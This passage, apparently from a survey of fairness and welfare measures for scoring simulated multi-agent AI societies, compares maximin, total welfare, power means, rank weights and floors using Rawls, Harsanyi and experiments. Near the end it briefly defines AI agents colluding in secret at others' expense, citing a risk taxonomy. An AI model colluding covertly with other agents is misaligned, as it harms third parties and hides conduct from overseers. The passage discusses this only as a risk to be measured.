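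The minimum does not meet these conditions. Both agents are indifferent between a certain (5, 5) and a coin toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0), but the expected minimum is 5 for the first and 0 for the second. A defender of maximin has to reject one of the theorem's assumptions, for example by agreeing with Fleurbaey that people's indifference before the toss does not determine how good the results are.

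The theorem supports adding up utilities, which are numbers that represent a person's choices under risk, rather than berries. Suppose every agent's owner is indifferent between 9 berries for certain and a coin toss between 1 and 25. Square roots fit this choice, because √9 = 3 is halfway between √1 = 1 and √25 = 5. The square roots sum to 12.6 in A, 14.7 in B and 16 in C, so C still ranks first. If the owners were more cautious and considered the same toss equal to only 5 berries, logarithms would fit. The sums would then be 9.2, 10.2 and 9.7, and B would rank first. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports total welfare only if the recorded scores reflect how much the outcomes matter to the people concerned.

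Rawls objected that utilities of this kind reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they measure how much people care about the outcomes. For example, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 may badly need $1,000 and hardly miss $5.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi argues against maximin mainly with examples. In one, someone in New York has two job offers, a dull one there and an excellent one in Chicago that they can take only by flying. The worst outcome of flying is a fatal crash, so maximin rules out the flight however small the risk. Harsanyi adds that a person who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

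He gives further examples of maximin as a principle of distribution. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life. Maximin gives the drug to the second patient, who is worse off. In another example, an extremely expensive treatment would slightly help the worst-off person in a large society, but paying for it would deprive many others of higher education. Maximin requires the treatment regardless of how many people lose out or how much they lose.

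Maximin also ranks A as worse off if it changes from (10, 10, 10, 10) to (9.99, 1000, 1000, 1000), because one agent's loss of 0.01 points outweighs the others' total gain of 2,970.

Rawls replied that Harsanyi's medical and educational examples were too small in scale, because maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi answered that the examples are easy to enlarge, since a country also has to decide whether scarce medical resources should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply, and why.

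Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved cannot by itself make the difference. Rawls's reply is more convincing if it concerns the kind of decision, since basic institutions shape whole lives and a doctor's choice is one event in a life. Rawls had also argued that such extreme trade-offs would not arise under just institutions. But a simulation designer can create any trade-off, and steep ones do occur. Among the groups of seven learning agents in the river-cleaning game, the society with the higher minimum produced about 13 fewer apples in total for each apple that the worst-off agent gained.

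Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation in areas such as taxation, where it helps that maximin does not require detailed comparisons of utility. He believed that it usually has much the same practical implications as utilitarianism, but that maximin is wrong where the two differ. An evaluator cannot assume such close agreement in a simulated society. In Woodgate and Ajmeri's berry harvest, the two measures ranked six of the ten pairs in opposite orders.

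Moehler argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about probabilities because they hold different moral ideals. He links Rawls's model to autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi's to impersonality, which treats the utilities of different people as parts of one total. If Moehler is right, decision theory alone cannot settle the dispute.

### What the metric leaves out of Rawls's theory

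If maximin applies only to the basic structure of a society, Rawls's argument does not directly support using it to score four agents over 50 time steps. The metric also differs from the difference principle in whose outcomes it compares. Shenoy and Martin describe the principle in terms of representative members of economic classes, whereas minimum experience is the score of one agent. Suppose two agents have poor allotments and two have rich ones:

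| Society | Agents on poor allotments | Agents on rich allotments | Minimum | Average on poor allotments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 and 9 | 12 and 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Q | 5 and 5 | 12 and 12 | 5 | 5 |

Q has the higher minimum experience, but the poorer class has a higher average in P. Rawls also cared about what people in a given position could expect over their lives, so a role's average over many runs is closer to his principle than the lowest score in each run.

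Rawls also ranks the difference principle below equal basic liberties and fair opportunity. A simulated society could have a high minimum even though one agent gives orders to all the others and exiles those that disobey. Rawls would object to such a society if its members were people, whatever their shares. *Social Progress... A Compass*, by Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues, also distinguishes how good a state of affairs is from how it came about, and it treats respect for basic rights as the least controversial principle of social justice. Neither the minimum nor the total measures how an outcome came about, such as whether agents earned their berries or stole them.

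### Many small gains and one grave loss

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of persons. A person can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, where the losers and the winners are different people. In C, the agent with 1 point gets nothing from the 75 points that the others have.

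He also appealed to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi found this reading forced. In his view, using someone as a means involves using their body or abilities for others' benefit without proper concern for their interests, which is different from giving a scarce resource to someone who needs it more. He added that if denying someone resources did count as using that person as a means, maximin would also mean using everyone whose important needs came second to a trivial need of the worst-off person.

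Harsanyi's distinction applies to some of the simulated societies. In the river-cleaning game, for example, the two poorest of five benevolent agents did nearly all the cleaning. If the agents were people, those two would have a stronger complaint that the group was using them than would someone who only had a poor allotment in a berry harvest. An evaluator would have to record work as well as scores to see the difference.

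Adding up scores also lets enough small gains outweigh any loss. Suppose one agent has 6 points and all the others have 10. If the worst-off agent falls to 1 and each of the others gains 0.1, the total rises if there are at least 51 others. Maximin avoids this result, but under maximin no gains to better-off agents can make up for even a tiny loss to the worst-off one.

Fleurbaey and the economist Bertil Tungodden showed how difficult it is to avoid both extremes. In a simplified version of the argument, an evaluator who wants to allow some trade-offs lets the poorest agent fall from 6 to 5.9 if another agent rises from 10 to a much higher score, such as 110. If the evaluator accepts a similar trade at every level down to 1, then 50 such trades lower the poorest agent by 5 points and raise 50 others by 100 points each.

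Now suppose those 50 agents share their gains with many others who also have 10 points. Sharing makes the scores more equal without changing the total, so an evaluator who cares about equality should not object. With 50,000 better-off agents, each gains 0.1. The evaluator has then accepted a grave loss to one agent for tiny gains to agents that were already better off. With more agents, each gain could be as small as one likes.

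To avoid this conclusion, the evaluator has to reject at least one step:

- **Trade-offs at every level.** Below some level, no gain to better-off agents would justify a further loss to the poorest. A guaranteed floor works this way.
- **Sharing.** Many small gains may be worth less than a few large ones with the same total, even when sharing them would reduce inequality.
- **Independence from bystanders.** The argument assumes that each trade remains acceptable however many unaffected agents there are.
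- **Consistency.** The argument also assumes that if one society is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

Each option has a drawback. If the floor is 5 points, for example, a fall from 5.01 to 4.99 could matter more than a fall from 9 to 6.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism falls between the two rules. It holds that a gain of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that large enough gains to others can still outweigh it. An evaluator can apply this view by taking a concave function of each agent's score before adding the results. With the logarithm, raising one agent from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 10 to 20. Of the three societies, B then ranks first, C second and A third.

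The calculation is the same as for Harsanyi's cautious owners, but the reasons differ. The owners' logarithms describe how much additional berries matter to them. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse off even when the scores already accurately reflect what the outcomes are worth to each person. An evaluator who curves the scores twice, once for each reason, should say so, because the combined effect can be much stronger than either alone.

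Prioritarianism gives weight to how badly off someone is, not to inequality itself. A prioritarian would therefore see no benefit in reducing the three richer agents in C to 1 point each, even though that would make everyone equal.

Harsanyi's theorem presents a difficulty for prioritarianism. Suppose an agent's scores accurately represent its owner's utilities, and the agent can take 4 points for certain or toss a coin for 10 or nothing. The owner prefers the coin toss, which has an expected utility of 5. But if the evaluator averages the square roots of the possible results, the toss scores 1.58 and the certain option scores 2, so the evaluator would overrule the only person affected. A prioritarian can accept this or apply the extra weight to expected scores instead, but then the evaluator may ignore how unequal the results will be.

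Prioritarianism also allows many small gains to outweigh one agent's large loss, though it requires more of them than total welfare does. If we add the logarithms of the scores, 181 agents that each rise from 10 to 10.1 outweigh one agent's fall from 6 to 1, compared with 51 agents if we add the scores themselves.

### Agents and the people they represent

Rawls and Harsanyi both wrote about people. Some of their premises apply to the people whom agents represent, the principals, but not to the software itself:

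| Premise | Software agents | Principals |
|---|---|---|
| One individual's gain cannot make up for another's loss | Several agents may bring gains to the same owner | Holds between different owners |
| The worst off must be able to accept the principles | A designer can train or instruct an agent to comply | An owner can refuse to take part |
| The same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences | Agents with different designs need not have comparable preferences | Holds roughly for human owners |
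| Each individual has an equal chance of taking any place | An operator can add places by copying an agent | The number of people stays the same |

The third premise comes from Harsanyi's account of comparing people's utilities. He thought that someone with your biology and life history would have your preferences, so comparing two people amounts to imagining yourself in each one's situation. That reasoning does little to help us compare a language model with an agent trained to gather berries.

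A rank reversal can disappear when scores are counted by owner instead of by agent. If one person owns all four agents and cares only about their combined score, A is worth 40 to that person and C is worth 76, and nobody suffers from the single low score in C. If one person owns the first two agents and another owns the other two, A gives each owner 20 points, while C gives them 26 and 50. C is then a Pareto improvement for the owners, although its worst-off agent scores 9 points less than the worst-off agent in A. The conflict remains if each agent has a different owner. It also remains if one person owns the first agent and another owns the other three, because A then gives the owners 10 and 30 points and C gives them 1 and 75.

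An agent that its operator can copy or replace may have no moral claim to a good outcome, but the person it represents does. Suppose an agent negotiates medical care for a patient and fails. Replacing the agent restores the software but does not give the patient the missed treatment. The evaluator should therefore record the patient's outcome and keep that record after the operator replaces the agent.

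Copying also affects the average. Suppose one owner has an agent with 1 point and another has three agents with 25 points each, as in C. The average over agents is 19, but it is 13 if the evaluator first averages each owner's scores. If the second owner adds 96 copies that also score 25, the average over agents rises to 24.76, while the average over owners stays at 13. Harsanyi's equal chance gives everyone the same weight only if the observer is equally likely to be each person, not each copy.

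A score cannot show whether any artificial agents have interests of their own. If some did, the arguments about separate individuals would apply to them directly, and an operator who copied one would create another individual with a moral claim.

Endriss and Maudet apply Rawls's question to the owners of software agents and think the answer depends on the application. If several owners have jointly paid for an earth observation satellite, each should receive a fair share of its use, and maximin may be the most suitable rule. In online commerce, where agents have no commitments to one another, they think protecting the worst-off agent matters little, and they suggest that the designer at least ensure Pareto optimal outcomes.

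The examples suggest that owners who share a cost or depend on a common resource have stronger claims on one another than strangers who happen to trade. But a lack of prior commitment does not show that every outcome is acceptable. For example, a marketplace might be the only source of a necessary medicine, and a buyer whose agent always loses there could be in serious trouble.

### Who assigns the places

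In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins (2023) modeled the veil of ignorance as a game. One player builds a society, and then a second player decides which of its members the builder becomes. The builder's payoff is that member's score.

If the second player is an adversary who can freely choose the builder's place, the builder always becomes the worst-off member, so the best strategy is to build the society with the highest minimum. If the rules instead give the builder an equal chance of each place, the best strategy is to build the society with the highest average.

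Cousins also considers an adversary with limited power. Suppose it must give each of the n members a probability of at least γ/n, where γ is between 0 and 1, but can distribute the remaining probability freely. It puts all the remainder on the worst-off member, so the builder's expected score is

γ × average + (1 − γ) × minimum.

This is 10 for A, 6 + 8γ for B and 1 + 18γ for C. The builder chooses A if γ is below 0.5 and C if it is above. At 0.5, the worst-off place has a total probability of 62.5%, which is also where Harsanyi's observer would switch.

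The second player may also be a friend. A friend who cared only about the builder would always give the builder the best place, so the builder would choose C for its 25 points. In Cousins's version, the friend cares about everyone in the society and makes the builder's place depend on which society the builder creates. For example, a friend who preferred B could promise the builder the best place in B and the worst place in any other society. The builder would get 20 points from B, 10 from A and 1 from C, and so would build B.

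Cousins shows that a friend of this kind can lead a selfish builder to maximise any of a family of averages that give extra weight to low scores. But this result cannot justify any of these averages, because the friend must already favour the one being maximised.

The game is more useful for deciding whether an owner should let an agent join a society. If established agents can push newcomers into the worst role, the minimum is a good guide to what the owner should expect. If the platform assigns roles at random, the average is a better guide for an owner who can tolerate an occasional bad result. These reasons are self-interested, however, and an owner whose agent is sure of a good place may still owe something to whoever gets the worst one.

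### What people choose for others

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, studied the question experimentally. They asked participants to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests, and showed how much each guest would like each option. One of their examples had four drinks:

| Drink | Guests' utilities | Total | Minimum | Difference | Best by |
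|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | Equality |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | 3 | Minimum |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | 7 | Total |
| Fourth | 2 and 12 | 14 | 2 | 10 | Maximum |

In most of the other sets, the same drink was best by several measures. The researchers therefore used many sets and a statistical model to infer which measures best explained each pattern of choices.

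Maximin described participants' choices best, though total welfare and a preference for equality also fitted. The choices remained close to maximin in later experiments where the task had several steps. But when Gates and colleagues told participants that they were players in the task, their choices moved towards the highest total.

These results are relevant to shared assistants because the researchers asked what a decision-maker without a personal stake should do. But the experiments involved only two recipients and positive utilities, so they could not test whether people would let many small gains outweigh one grave loss. In the example above, choosing the highest minimum raises the minimum by 1 point and lowers the total by only 2. Someone who accepts that trade might still reject maximin if it left 99 other people much worse off.

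Choices like these are evidence about people's attitudes, but they do not prove that maximin is the right moral rule, because the participants could be mistaken or following a habit that works well for choosing drinks. The shift among participants who became players also shows that their answers depended on their role. Still, a designer who wants people to accept a shared assistant has reason to consider these attitudes, since users may object if the assistant regularly leaves one of them with a poor result.

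## Using a measure between the minimum and the total

Maximin ranks societies only by their worst-off agent, while the utilitarian rule adds up all the scores without giving extra weight to low ones. An evaluator who finds both too extreme can give low scores extra weight, as prioritarians recommend, or set a minimum standard and then maximise the total. But these measures give different rankings of the societies in the running example, A = (10, 10, 10, 10), B = (6, 14, 16, 20) and C = (1, 25, 25, 25), so choosing an intermediate measure does not settle which society is best.

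### Power means and the Nash product

The power mean with exponent p is

M_p(u) = ((u1^p + ... + un^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean is the average of the scores. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, which ranks societies of the same size the same way as the Nash product. As p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the minimum.

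| p | A | B | C | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 10 | 14 | 19 | C |
| 0.5 | 10 | 13.4 | 16 | C |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 10 | 12.8 | 11.2 | B |
| −1 | 10 | 11.4 | 3.6 | B |
| −5 | 10 | 7.9 | 1.3 | A |
| No lower limit (minimum) | 10 | 6 | 1 | A |

C ranks first when p is above about 0.17, and A ranks first when p is below about −2.1. Between those values, B ranks first, although it has neither the highest minimum nor the highest total.

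If all agents have the same score, the power mean equals that score at every p, which makes the results easy to interpret. At p = 0, B is as good as a society in which every agent has 12.8 points, so an evaluator who uses the geometric mean would give up 1.2 points of B's average to make the scores equal. *Prophet Inequalities Beyond Utilitarian Social Welfare* (Halpern, Manohara and Psomas, 2026) notes that the power mean of a given set of scores never falls as p rises.

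The geometric mean, like a sum of logarithms, depends on proportional changes in the scores. From B to C, the poorest agent's score falls to a sixth of its value, while the other three scores grow by factors of 1.79, 1.56 and 1.25. Those three factors multiply to about 3.5, less than the 6 needed to offset the poorest agent's loss, so the geometric mean is lower in C.

Power means work poorly when scores can be zero or negative. Cousins notes that they generally require non-negative scores, which rules them out for games like Cleanup, where some agents end with negative scores. When p is 0 or lower, a single score of zero also makes the measure zero. The geometric mean (p = 0) therefore ranks (0, 25, 25, 25) below (1, 1, 1, 1) and equal to a society where every agent scores zero. If the evaluator scores dead agents at zero, the measure is zero whether one agent dies or all four do.

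Adding a small constant to every score avoids the zeros, but it can change the ranking. With 1 point added, the geometric mean of (0, 25, 25, 25) rises from 0 to 11.5, and that of (1, 1, 1, 1) rises from 1 to 2. An evaluator should use power means only if zero has a fixed meaning, such as no berries eaten.

### Weighting agents by rank

The generalised Gini function weights agents by their position in the society instead of by their score. The evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest, u(1) ≤ ... ≤ u(n), and calculates

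w1 × u(1) + w2 × u(2) + ... + wn × u(n),

where the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one rank to the next. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the first rank gives the minimum. With four agents, weights in the proportions 7, 5, 3 and 1 give the average multiplied by one minus the Gini index. For B that is 14 × (1 − 0.196) = 11.25.

Two simpler measures belong to the same family. The average of the worst-off fraction gives equal weight to the lowest scores and none to the rest. The weighted sum of the average and the minimum, which Cousins derived from an adversary with limited power, gives the worst-off agent extra weight and all the others equal weight.

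| Measure | A | B | C | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 7, 5, 3, 1 | 10 | 11.25 | 14.5 | C |
| Each weight half the one before | 10 | 10.4 | 12.2 | C |
| Each weight a third of the one before | 10 | 8.9 | 8.8 | A |
| Average of the worst-off half | 10 | 10 | 13 | C |
| Half average, half minimum | 10 | 10 | 10 | Tie |

No choice of weights puts B alone in first place, because any weights that favour the worst-off agent enough to rank B above C also rank A above B. For B to rank above C, 5w1 must be greater than 11w2 + 9w3 + 5w4. For B to rank above A, 4w1 must be less than 4w2 + 6w3 + 10w4. Together these require 6w2 + 1.5w3 to be less than 7.5w4, which is impossible because w2 and w3 are at least as large as w4.

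The choice of family can matter as much as the choice of parameter. Power means rank B higher because the importance of an additional point falls quickly as scores rise from 1 to 6 and more slowly after that. Rank weights depend only on the order of the scores, so the second-poorest agent has the same weight whether it is 1 point above the poorest or 1,000.

Rank weights also make the trade-off between two agents depend on how many others score between them. If each weight is half the one before and a society contains only the agents with 6 and 20 points, a point for the lower-scoring agent counts as much as 2 points for the other. In B, where two other agents score between them, it counts as much as 8. However, the generalised Gini function works with negative scores, and adding the same constant to every score does not change its ranking.

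The average of the worst-off fraction helps when minima are nearly always at their floor, but within the fraction, an agent with many points can still make up for one with few. C does best on the worst-off half because its second-poorest agent has 25 points, which more than makes up for the agent with 1. If the fraction is not a whole number of agents, the evaluator can count part of one. For example, the worst-off 30% of four agents is 1.2 agents, so B scores (6 + 0.2 × 14) / 1.2 = 7.3. A ranks first when the fraction is below 40%, and C when it is above.

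The weighted sum of average and minimum does not distinguish between agents in the middle and at the top. It ranks B equal to (6, 7, 7, 36), which has the same minimum and total. The evaluator also has to specify whether the weight applies to the average or the total. Half the total plus half the minimum gives 25 for A, 31 for B and 38.5 for C. The tie disappears because the total of four scores is four times their average. If the total were used in a society of 100 agents, the minimum would hardly count.

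Cousins also proposes a family of measures that combines rank weights with a power mean. The combination can have a much stronger effect than either part alone. When each weight is half the one before, C ranks first at p = 1, but lowering p to 0.5 is enough to put A first.

### The highest total above a floor

The remaining approach treats the minimum as a requirement. The evaluator sets a floor, excludes every society whose minimum is below it, and chooses the society with the highest total among the rest. A floor of 5 excludes C, so the evaluator chooses B. Any floor above 1 and up to 6 gives the same result, while a floor above 6 and up to 10 leaves only A.

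A floor is easy to explain and check, but it creates a sharp boundary. With a floor of 5, the evaluator would reject (4.99, 100, 100, 100) and accept (5, 6, 6, 6). When minima come from noisy simulations, a difference of 0.01 may be due to chance. Above the floor, the rule compares only totals, so it prefers (6, 6, 6, 39) to B because its total is 1 point higher. If no society meets the floor, the evaluator needs a second rule, such as choosing the society with the highest minimum.

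A softer version subtracts a penalty of k points from the total for each point by which an agent is below the floor. C's poorest agent is 4 points below a floor of 5, so C scores 76 − 4k and B scores 56. B ranks higher if k is above 5. This removes the boundary, but the evaluator has to choose k as well as the floor f.

### What groups chose behind an experimental veil

Floors have more experimental support than any other intermediate measure. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, reported experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland that imitated Rawls's veil of ignorance. Each group of five discussed four principles for distributing income:

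- the highest minimum
- the highest average
- the highest average with a guaranteed floor
- the highest average with a limit on the range of incomes

The experimenters used the group's choice to select an income distribution. In most sessions they then gave each member a random place in it and paid them accordingly. In others, pay depended on correcting spelling mistakes in sociology texts, a task the members knew nothing about when they chose.

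Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the highest average with a floor. Ten groups chose the highest average, as Harsanyi would have predicted, and only one chose the highest minimum. Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters asked the groups to vote after five minutes instead of letting them talk as long as they liked.

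Participants wanted to make sure that nobody would starve, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to become rich. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare this with the philosopher Richard Hare's argument that people insure their houses because losing one without being able to buy another would be a calamity. That is a reason to rule out calamities, but not to make the worst outcome as good as possible no matter what else is given up.

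The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American sites, slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer used as a poverty line. In Poland, it was $19,700. Floors also varied by thousands of dollars between groups at the same site.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the choice of a floor has some moral authority because people with different backgrounds reached it while reasoning impartially. The Polish and North American students, for example, had different attitudes to risk and to the role of the individual, but those differences did not predict what their groups chose.

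There are reasons to discount the result. The principle with a floor covers everything between the other two main options, since a floor of zero gives the highest average and the highest attainable floor gives maximin. Anyone with an intermediate view would probably choose it, even someone who would have preferred a geometric mean had one been offered. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, also found that several biases in risky decisions carry over to choices about fair distribution. If so, a preference for floors may partly reflect how people react to possible losses.

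The participants' concern about incentives does not carry over directly to simulated societies either. If a guaranteed income makes agents gather less, the recorded scores are already lower, so an evaluator who also adjusted for incentives would count the effect twice.

By contrast, maximin best described people's choices in the experiments on choosing drinks for two guests. This may be partly because people were choosing for others, while Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants were deciding their own pay. The small stakes may also matter, because neither guest risked a disaster that a floor could prevent.

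### Waldron's social minimum

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that Rawls's premises support a floor better than they support maximin. *Social minimum*, a set of Pomona College course notes, explains the argument. Rawls thought people behind the veil would reject utilitarianism partly because they might be unable to live by it if they lost out. Waldron asked what they would choose if the alternative were utilitarianism with a guaranteed minimum.

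With the guarantee, nobody would be so badly off that they could not accept the society's principles, so people's fear of that outcome no longer counts in favour of Rawls's principles. Above the guaranteed level, people could expect to gain more from a high average than from principles that always put the worst-off first.

A defender of Rawls can reply that accepting a society wholeheartedly requires more than having enough. People also compare themselves with others, especially those they live and work with, and may resent a large gap even if their own needs are met. Waldron held that absolute poverty threatens people's commitment to their society, but that inequality does not if there is a floor. Whether inequality above a floor weakens commitment is partly a factual question, and the answer could differ between societies.

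Waldron's minimum depends on needs. If each agent in the running example acts for a person who needs 5 points' worth of medicine, the floor is 5 and B ranks first. If the person needs 8, only A qualifies. Where scores are unrelated to anyone's needs, as with berries in a game, the evaluator has to choose the floor on other grounds. Even for people, the nature and justification of such a minimum are intensely controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum*.

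### Six objectives compared

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the decisions a society faces. Caiata and colleagues compared six objectives in multi-agent bandits, in which a group repeatedly chooses one option from a list and every agent receives its own reward from that option. They generated 7,776 cases with two to ten agents and two to ten options. For each objective, they calculated the best way to divide the group's choices among the options, assuming the average rewards were known.

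They scored the results on three scales. The first is the share of the highest possible total that the group achieves. The second is equality. The third is procedural fairness, which measures how close the agents come to having equal influence, meaning that an equal part of the group's choices goes to each agent's favourite option.

| Objective | Share of maximum total | Equality | Equal influence |
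|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Nash product | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Generalised Gini | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Least inequality | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal influence | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Maximising the minimum reduced the total by 4% on average, well below the worst-case limits for groups of these sizes. Maximising the Nash product barely reduced it. Minimising inequality reduced the total the most, which fits the earlier warning against using inequality alone to rank societies.

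The differences were larger when Caiata and colleagues used real preferences. They took 50 people's rankings of four options and assigned rewards of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 to each person's first to fourth choices:

| Objective | Share of maximum total | Equality | Equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Nash product | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Generalised Gini | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
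| Minimum | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Least inequality | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Equal influence | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Here the Nash product lost 1% of the total and greatly reduced inequality, while maximin lost 20%. The generalised Gini function had the same scores as maximin because its weights halved with each person, starting from the worst-off, so the ten worst-off people had 99.9% of the weight and the other 40 shared the rest. In a society of four, the same rule puts only 53% of the weight on the worst-off agent and 47% on the other three. An evaluator who wants a similar balance in larger groups has to make the weights fall more slowly.

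These results do not show how well the worst-off agent did, because Caiata and colleagues do not report the minimum. Their equality scale also penalises inequality only lightly. It subtracts from 1 the average squared difference between agents' rewards, measured against the most equal result possible. If two agents could have had equal rewards but received 0.7 and 0.4, the score would still be 0.91. In the generated cases, rewards came from a distribution centred on 0.5, so few agents had much to lose from any decision.

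Caiata and colleagues object to relying on any measure of outcomes. Suppose option A gives the first agent a score of 1 and the second agent 0, while option B gives them 0.99 and 1. Maximizing the Nash product means always choosing B, so the first agent never gets its favourite option. They consider this unfair because the first agent has no influence. But choosing A and B equally often would raise the first agent's score only from 0.99 to 0.995 and lower the second's from 1 to 0.5, which is hard to justify if the agents care only about results.

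Sometimes a single rule does well for a whole family of measures. Halpern and colleagues studied an item that must go to one of several agents who arrive one at a time. Each agent's value for the item becomes known on arrival, and the rule must either give that agent the item or pass them over for good. For the power mean at every p up to 1, the rule that maximises the lowest expected value guarantees at least 70.6% of what could be achieved if all the values were known in advance. The best possible guarantee for the average alone is about 74.5% in large groups, so protecting the worst-placed agent lowers the guarantee only a little. The result assumes that all agents' values come from the same distribution, so it does not cover societies where some agents always benefit less than others.

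### Choosing p or a weight

An evaluator can choose p by considering a trade between two agents. Suppose one has 10 points and the other has 20. How many points could the richer agent lose for the poorer one to gain one point, before the change stopped being an improvement? For small changes, the power mean sets this limit at 2^(1 − p), so each answer corresponds to a value of p:

| Largest acceptable loss per point gained | p | Society that ranks first |
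|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | C |
| 2 | 0 | B |
| 4 | −1 | B |
| 8 | −2 | B |
| 16 | −3 | A |

One answer is not enough to settle p, because the value it implies commits the evaluator to many other answers. If the richer agent has R times as much as the poorer one, the evaluator will let it lose points at a rate of up to R^(1 − p) for each point the poorer one gains. In C, where R is 25, an evaluator who chose p = −1 would let a richer agent lose up to 625 points for each point the poorest gained. If they would stop at 50, that implies p = −0.22. No single power mean fits both answers, but B ranks first at either value, so the evaluator does not need to reconcile them to rank these three societies.

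For a generalised Gini function, the acceptable loss is the ratio of the two agents' weights. To form a weighted sum, the evaluator can add λ times the minimum to the total, where λ is the number of points of total welfare they would give up to raise the minimum by one point. A, B and C tie when λ is 4.

The same method applies to the five societies in Woodgate and Ajmeri's berry harvest. The maximin-trained society ranks first if λ is below about 1.2, and the egalitarian society ranks first if λ is above about 30.5. PriENE, which averages the signals from several principles, ranks first in between. People who disagree widely about how much the worst-off agent matters could therefore agree on PriENE, if the published averages are accurate.

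Measurements can inform these answers, for example by showing that an agent with 1 point is about to starve, but they cannot show that a loss of 4 points is acceptable and a loss of 5 is not. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but adds that simple addition is only one of many functions that the correct morality might require us to maximise. Caiata and colleagues also hold that every choice of fairness measure is a value judgement.

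An evaluator who has already seen the results can abuse this freedom by picking a p that puts A, B or C first. Choosing the measure and its parameter before running the societies prevents this. As with uncertain scales, the evaluator can also publish the values of p at which the ranking changes.

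## Matching the measure to a safety question

Choosing a measure in advance is easier if the evaluator knows which failure to look for, but there is little established guidance. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop, current risk frameworks are not equipped for risks that arise from whole systems of agents.

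### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among AI agents into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same objective fail to achieve it.
- **Conflict:** agents with different objectives reach an outcome that leaves room for a Pareto improvement.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they should not, usually in secret and at someone else's expense.

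The choice between the two measures hardly matters for miscoordination, because agents with identical scores have a minimum equal to their average. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in 2. If each driver scores 1 for a clear path and 0 otherwise, the average and the minimum are both 0.225 for the trained pair and 0.95 for the untrained pair. Neither measure includes the patient in the ambulance, who has the most to lose.

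Conflict in this sense excludes some bad outcomes between agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 4, 1 and 0, mutual defection is a conflict because both agents would gain from mutual cooperation. Exploitation, with scores of (10, 0), does not count as conflict, because every other outcome is worse for the exploiter. An evaluator who checks only for Pareto improvements will therefore miss exploitation, even though one agent gets nothing.

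### Severe harm to any one party

To determine whether anyone has suffered severe harm, an evaluator needs either the minimum or a count of the parties below a threshold. When the threshold is the same for everyone, both measures give the same answer, since the minimum is below the threshold exactly when the count is at least one, but they can differ on which society is worse.

Two hypothetical societies each have 100 agents, and the threshold for severe harm is 3 points. In the first, one agent has 1 point and the rest have 10. In the second, 20 agents have 2 points and the rest have 10. The second society has the higher minimum, but 20 of its agents are below the threshold, compared with one in the first. The minimum measures how severe the worst harm is, so finding out how many parties suffer severe harm requires counting the agents below the threshold.

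Used on its own, a count of agents below a threshold can reward making the worst-off agent worse off. With a threshold of 3, for example, if two agents go from (2, 2.9) to (0, 3.1), the count falls from two to one even though the worse-off agent has dropped to zero. Reporting the minimum alongside the count reveals this. The threshold, like a floor, should reflect each party's needs, which may differ.

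### Overall damage

Total welfare is the better starting point when small losses spread across many parties. Hammond and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour tolerable in one agent may compound when many agents interact. Suppose 10,000 users each start with 100 points. An error that takes 0.1 points from every user lowers total welfare by 1,000 points but the minimum only to 99.9. An error that takes 50 points from one user does a twentieth as much total damage but lowers the minimum to 50.

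Cobben and colleagues define both measures but use total welfare in their main results. Total welfare suits questions about overall damage better than questions about severe harm to one side.

Total welfare lets benefits to some parties cancel damage to others. If three parties' scores change by −50, +30 and +30, the total rises by 10 points, and an evaluator who looked only at the total would report no damage. To measure damage, the evaluator should add up the losses separately from the gains, which here gives 50 points.

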